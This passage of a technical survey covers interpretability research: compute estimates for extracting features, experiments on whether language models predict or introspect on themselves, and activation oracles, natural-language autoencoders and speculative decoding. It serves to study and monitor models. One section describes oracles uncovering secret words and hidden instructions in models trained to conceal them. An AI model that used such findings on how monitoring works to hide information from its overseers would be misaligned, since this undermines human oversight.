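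Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, tried a simpler task on trained weights. He made 60,000 image networks by retraining about a third of the weights of an existing one, each time to recognise a randomly chosen kind of object. A reader network then identified the object from the retrained weights 71% of the time, out of 1,000 possible kinds. The reader had 400 million weights, over 300 times as many as each image network.

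The reader network did much worse on image networks that recognised two kinds of object. Its top two guesses included at least one of the correct objects 29% of the time and both 1.4% of the time. Atkinson also shuffled the neurons in some image networks without moving their connections to match, which should destroy what the networks had learned. When he shuffled one layer, the reader still did much better than chance, so it was partly relying on statistics of the weights that don't determine what a network does. He noted in December 2024 that every published attempt had used a medium-sized network to read a small or tiny one.

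### The unmeasured cost of a full account

No published extraction seems to account for everything a capable model does, so nobody has measured how much work a complete one would take. Researchers have recently replaced all of a language model's attention and MLP matrices with sparse ones, but they had to train the replacements further, and they would still have to explain the sparser model.

A rough extrapolation suggests why a full extraction could take so much more compute than the published ones. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that mapping all the concepts in a leading model may take billions or trillions of features. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs grows roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. The arithmetic per token also grows with the number of features, so the total compute grows roughly as the number of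 features to the power 1.65.

A transcoder with 2 million features for the 2.6-billion-weight Gemma 2 takes 1.2% of the computation used to train the model. If it follows the same trend, a transcoder with about 29 million features would take as much computation as training the model, and one with a billion would take over 300 times as much. This is consistent with what Templeton and colleagues wrote in 2024.

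Extraction could take less compute than estimated. A small model may have far fewer than a billion features, and Ameisen and colleagues think that skipping the zeros could reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to 13 for this model, which is half its number of layers. But Gao and colleagues point out that their trend can't continue indefinitely, because each feature eventually needs enough examples to learn from, which would increase the compute. Larger models also needed larger autoencoders for the same accuracy, so the ratio of extraction compute to training compute may change as models grow.

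## How well language models predict themselves and one another

The theorems on mutual prediction rule out guarantees, but two minds of equal power might still guess each other's behaviour well. Researchers can measure how well language models do this by training one model to predict another's answers, then comparing the predictions with the other model's actual answers. They can also test whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider does. It might, because the same weights produce both its answers and its predictions. Researchers call such an advantage privileged access. People seem to have it to some of their own states, such as hunger, which they can notice without watching themselves eat.

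### Predicting one's own answers

Much of the later work responds to an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models questions such as what the second character of their output would be if they had to continue a certain list of animals. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such questions, with answers obtained by running it. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first, then tested both on new sets of prompts.

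Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one model being better at everything. More data wouldn't have let GPT-4o predict Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

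The self-trained models also learned things about their own behaviour that weren't in their training data. Suppose a model continues a list with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so that the second letter is "a" 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues had trained the models only on their single most likely answers, but when Llama predicted probabilities like that 70%, it was off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 for the outsider. In another test, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without any new questions about itself. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

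Still, the models mispredicted about half of their own very short answers. When asked about longer answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive or what they would name a story's main character, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

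Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The earlier layers would compute the word that the model would output, and the later layers would pick out its second letter. This would explain why the models have trouble predicting their own film reviews, since writing a review takes hundreds of forward passes and the model has only one in which to predict it. Self-prediction would also save no work, because the model still does a full forward pass, on a question that is longer than the original prompt.

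### Is it really self-knowledge?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a strict test of introspection proposed by Song and colleagues. A model's report about itself must be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, the 2024 result is weak evidence, because an outsider allowed to run Llama on the original prompt could read off the second letter.

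In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues applied the idea to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low, and other models judged the same thing from the prompt and the sentence alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that the model that wrote the sentence had no advantage. Any reader can infer from a garbled sentence that the temperature was probably high.

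Models don't seem to have special access to their knowledge of grammar either. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and it can also answer whether a sentence is grammatical. Song and colleagues compared these answers with the probabilities in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. But these models hadn't been trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before training.

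Other experiments change a model's activations to test whether the model detects the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that Claude models sometimes do. Singh and colleagues tried this on open models and added a condition in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two of the models that had seemed to detect tampering often reported it in this condition too. When given "someone altered the prompt" as a possible answer, Llama 3.1 70B could hardly tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may just be detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but don't claim to have shown that models lack it.

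An outside observer can also do better than a model at detecting changes to the model's activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a 32-billion-weight model nine sentences and altered its activations for one of them. The model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time. A probe, a very simple classifier trained on the model's activations, found it 99.1% of the time. The probe was right 98.3% of the time even early in the model's training, when the model was still guessing at random, and it did well above chance when the model had random weights. The change is therefore easy to detect in the activations, and a model may be able to report it without any wider ability to inspect its own workings.

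Training can tie a model's reports more closely to its internal state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) does this for simple internal signals, but leaves open whether an outsider trained the same way would do as well. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned, but doesn't think it shows that models are explicitly aware of how they process anything. This view fits the evidence better than denying the advantage or treating it as proof of such awareness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but isn't reliable.

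### Models that explain their own computations

If models do have some privileged access, researchers might use it to explain them. Belinda Li calls this programme introspective interpretability. In *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), Li sets three conditions for a model to count as introspective:

- Its descriptions of itself match its behaviour or internal workings.
- If training changes the behaviour, the descriptions change too, and the other way round.
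- Its descriptions are more accurate than those of another model with the same resources and access to its inputs and outputs.

The last condition makes introspective methods better than outside ones by definition, so the question is whether any model meets it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on three tasks in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. One task was to describe what a sparse autoencoder's feature represents, given only the pattern of numbers that makes it up. They used existing labels as the correct descriptions and trained several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B.

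| Explainer | Score on new features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

A copy of the target did better than a model almost nine times its size, particularly on whole activations, which none of the explainers had trained on. But the previous version of Llama did just as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from representing things in a similar way. Li and colleagues agree that similar activations predict good explanations. The table shows the 70-billion-weight model's scores after they trained a layer to translate between its activations and the target's, which raised the scores considerably.

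The other two tasks involved predicting how a change to a model's activations or input would affect its answer. Researchers can run a model on "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. After training, Qwen3-8B's predictions of the results of such swaps in itself were exactly right 64% of the time, against 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also learned to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. It was exactly right 83% of the time, up from 9% before training, against 58% for Llama.

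The result on hints seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Llama had no advantage in predicting when it would give in to "Are you sure?" This may be because the experiments used different outsiders. The earlier one used GPT-4o, which was stronger than the target, while this one used a model of about the same size as the target.

Li and colleagues trained a copy of a model to explain the original, so strictly speaking, none of these models explained itself. They used a copy because training changes a model and could make its explanations out of date. The copy learned from the results of other methods, so it would also learn their mistakes. The approach mainly saves data. With under 1% of the training features, the copy reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, so researchers could label a small share of a model's features and have the copy describe the rest. Li and colleagues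 recommend checking the important descriptions by other means. Li doubts that introspection will ever produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

### Asking one model about another's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle from a copy of the model whose activations it would read. They inserted activations where words would normally go, then added a question, such as whether the text that produced the activations was positive. In some training examples, the oracle had to recover the words just before or after that text.

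They then tested the oracles on models trained separately to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. In a third test, the target model had learned facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and the oracle was given only the target model's activations for the person's name. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

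These answers are useful as leads but not as evidence on their own. The oracles often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little information. They may also fail to detect particular concepts, which is the subject of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). Even a correct answer doesn't always show that an oracle has found information beyond the original text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct that text from the activations and answer from it.

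Training an oracle takes little computation. Training one for an 8-billion-weight model took 10 hours on one graphics processor and used 65 million tokens. This required about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a fifteenth of the computation used to train one of Gemma Scope's larger autoencoders. But answering each question takes as much computation as running the model on a text of the same length. If the activations, question and answer come to 100 tokens, the oracle uses about 1.6 trillion FLOPs, in addition to the computation for the run that produced the activations.

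Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without being given a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

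Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They also tested whether a description mattered by editing it. The description at the end of a line of poetry about grabbing a carrot mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the activation, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The poem's next line then ended with the new rhyme about half the time.

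Describing everything this way would take far more computation than running the model. Writing a 100-token description takes about 100 times the arithmetic the model used on the token being described. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the computation in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* by describing the average activation over up to 256 tokens. Averaging made it easier to catch invented facts that ran through a whole passage, but harder to find a secret word that appeared in only one place.

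Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B identified when a book was written, or a writer's native language, more accurately from descriptions of a few of its activations than from the text. Its activations apparently contained information that the model couldn't report when asked. This is a modest step towards the universal overseer described earlier, which would have all the information the model has. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger outside model may not need to read the activations.

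One model can be used to interpret another even if the two are unrelated. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained small adapters that translate other models' activations into a form that Qwen2.5-7B's describer could read. A classifier used the descriptions to identify properties of the models' behaviour with 85% to 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B's own activations.

### Descriptions without causes

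A false description can still be good enough to rebuild an activation. Suppose the describing network always writes "a loan refused to Mr Smith" when the applicant is called Jones. The rebuilding network can learn that "Smith" means Jones and produce the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, and that this is different from explaining what the activation does.

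Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. In an experiment by Chalnev, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often get the theme right and the details wrong, for instance by naming a king whom the text never mentions. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones near the end of training. They also found that longer training improved the rebuilt activations but made some descriptions less useful, such as those of how the model solved a mathematics problem.

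*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by whether they help someone predict how a model would respond to a changed prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code defined a function with inputs named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested that they were the limits of its output. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

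Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. In some trials it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders to look inside the target model. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models. The same was true when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions mentioned a causal link between the two only 0.6% of the time.

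Experiments provided the information that the descriptions lacked. In a full investigation, a language model tried 5 to 15 edits and ran the target many times on each. This cost $1 to $2, or less than 20 cents with cheaper investigators. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how such edits would affect them, and the models succeeded on new cases, including prompts from a source not used in training. The researchers don't claim that the models used introspection, and they note that anyone who can run the model could just try the edit. Running the model is therefore still more dependable for questions about causes, and it is often inexpensive.

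### Guessing the next word

Companies that serve language models rely on another kind of prediction, called speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens of a large model's answer. The large model then checks all the predicted tokens at once, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces the rejected token with one of its own. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why this does not change the distribution of the answers. If the large model assigns probability p to a predicted token and the draft model assigned it probability d, the large model accepts the token with probability p/d, or always if p is at least d. After a rejection, it samples the replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability.

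*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) notes that the average acceptance rate is the overlap between the two models' probabilities. If the large model gives "approved" and "rejected" 50% each, and the draft model gives them 70% and 30%, the overlap is 50% plus 30%, so the large model accepts 80% of the guesses.

A large model can accept most of a draft model's guesses even when the draft model is far smaller. In 2023 Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues used a translation model with 77 million weights to draft text for one with 11 billion, and the larger model accepted between 62% and 75% of the guesses. In 2024 DeepSeek reported that its V3 model accepted 85% to 90% of the guesses from a small added module, which reads V3's activations and guesses one extra token.

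Speculative decoding saves time but not arithmetic. Suppose a draft model predicts four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of acceptance. Each round then produces about 3.4 tokens on average, so the large model runs less than a third as many times as it would if it generated one token at a time. But it processes five positions in each round, which takes about one and a half times as much arithmetic per token. This is still faster because the large model processes the five positions together, and moving its weights out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

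The large model also corrects the draft model's mistakes as they occur, and the draft model continues from the corrected text. With a 90% acceptance rate, the draft model would get through 100 tokens without a correction only about once in 38,000 attempts.

The tokens the draft model gets right also tend to be the easy ones. *PARD-2* (2026) found that acceptance rises with the large model's confidence, which is usually high when grammar or a stock phrase leaves little choice. A weak chess player can likewise guess many of a grandmaster's moves, because recapturing is often the only sensible reply to a capture. Suppose the bank's model writes 50-word letters that are identical except for the word "approved" or "rejected". A draft model that always predicts "rejected" would get at least 98% of the words right, but it couldn't tell which applicants will get a loan.
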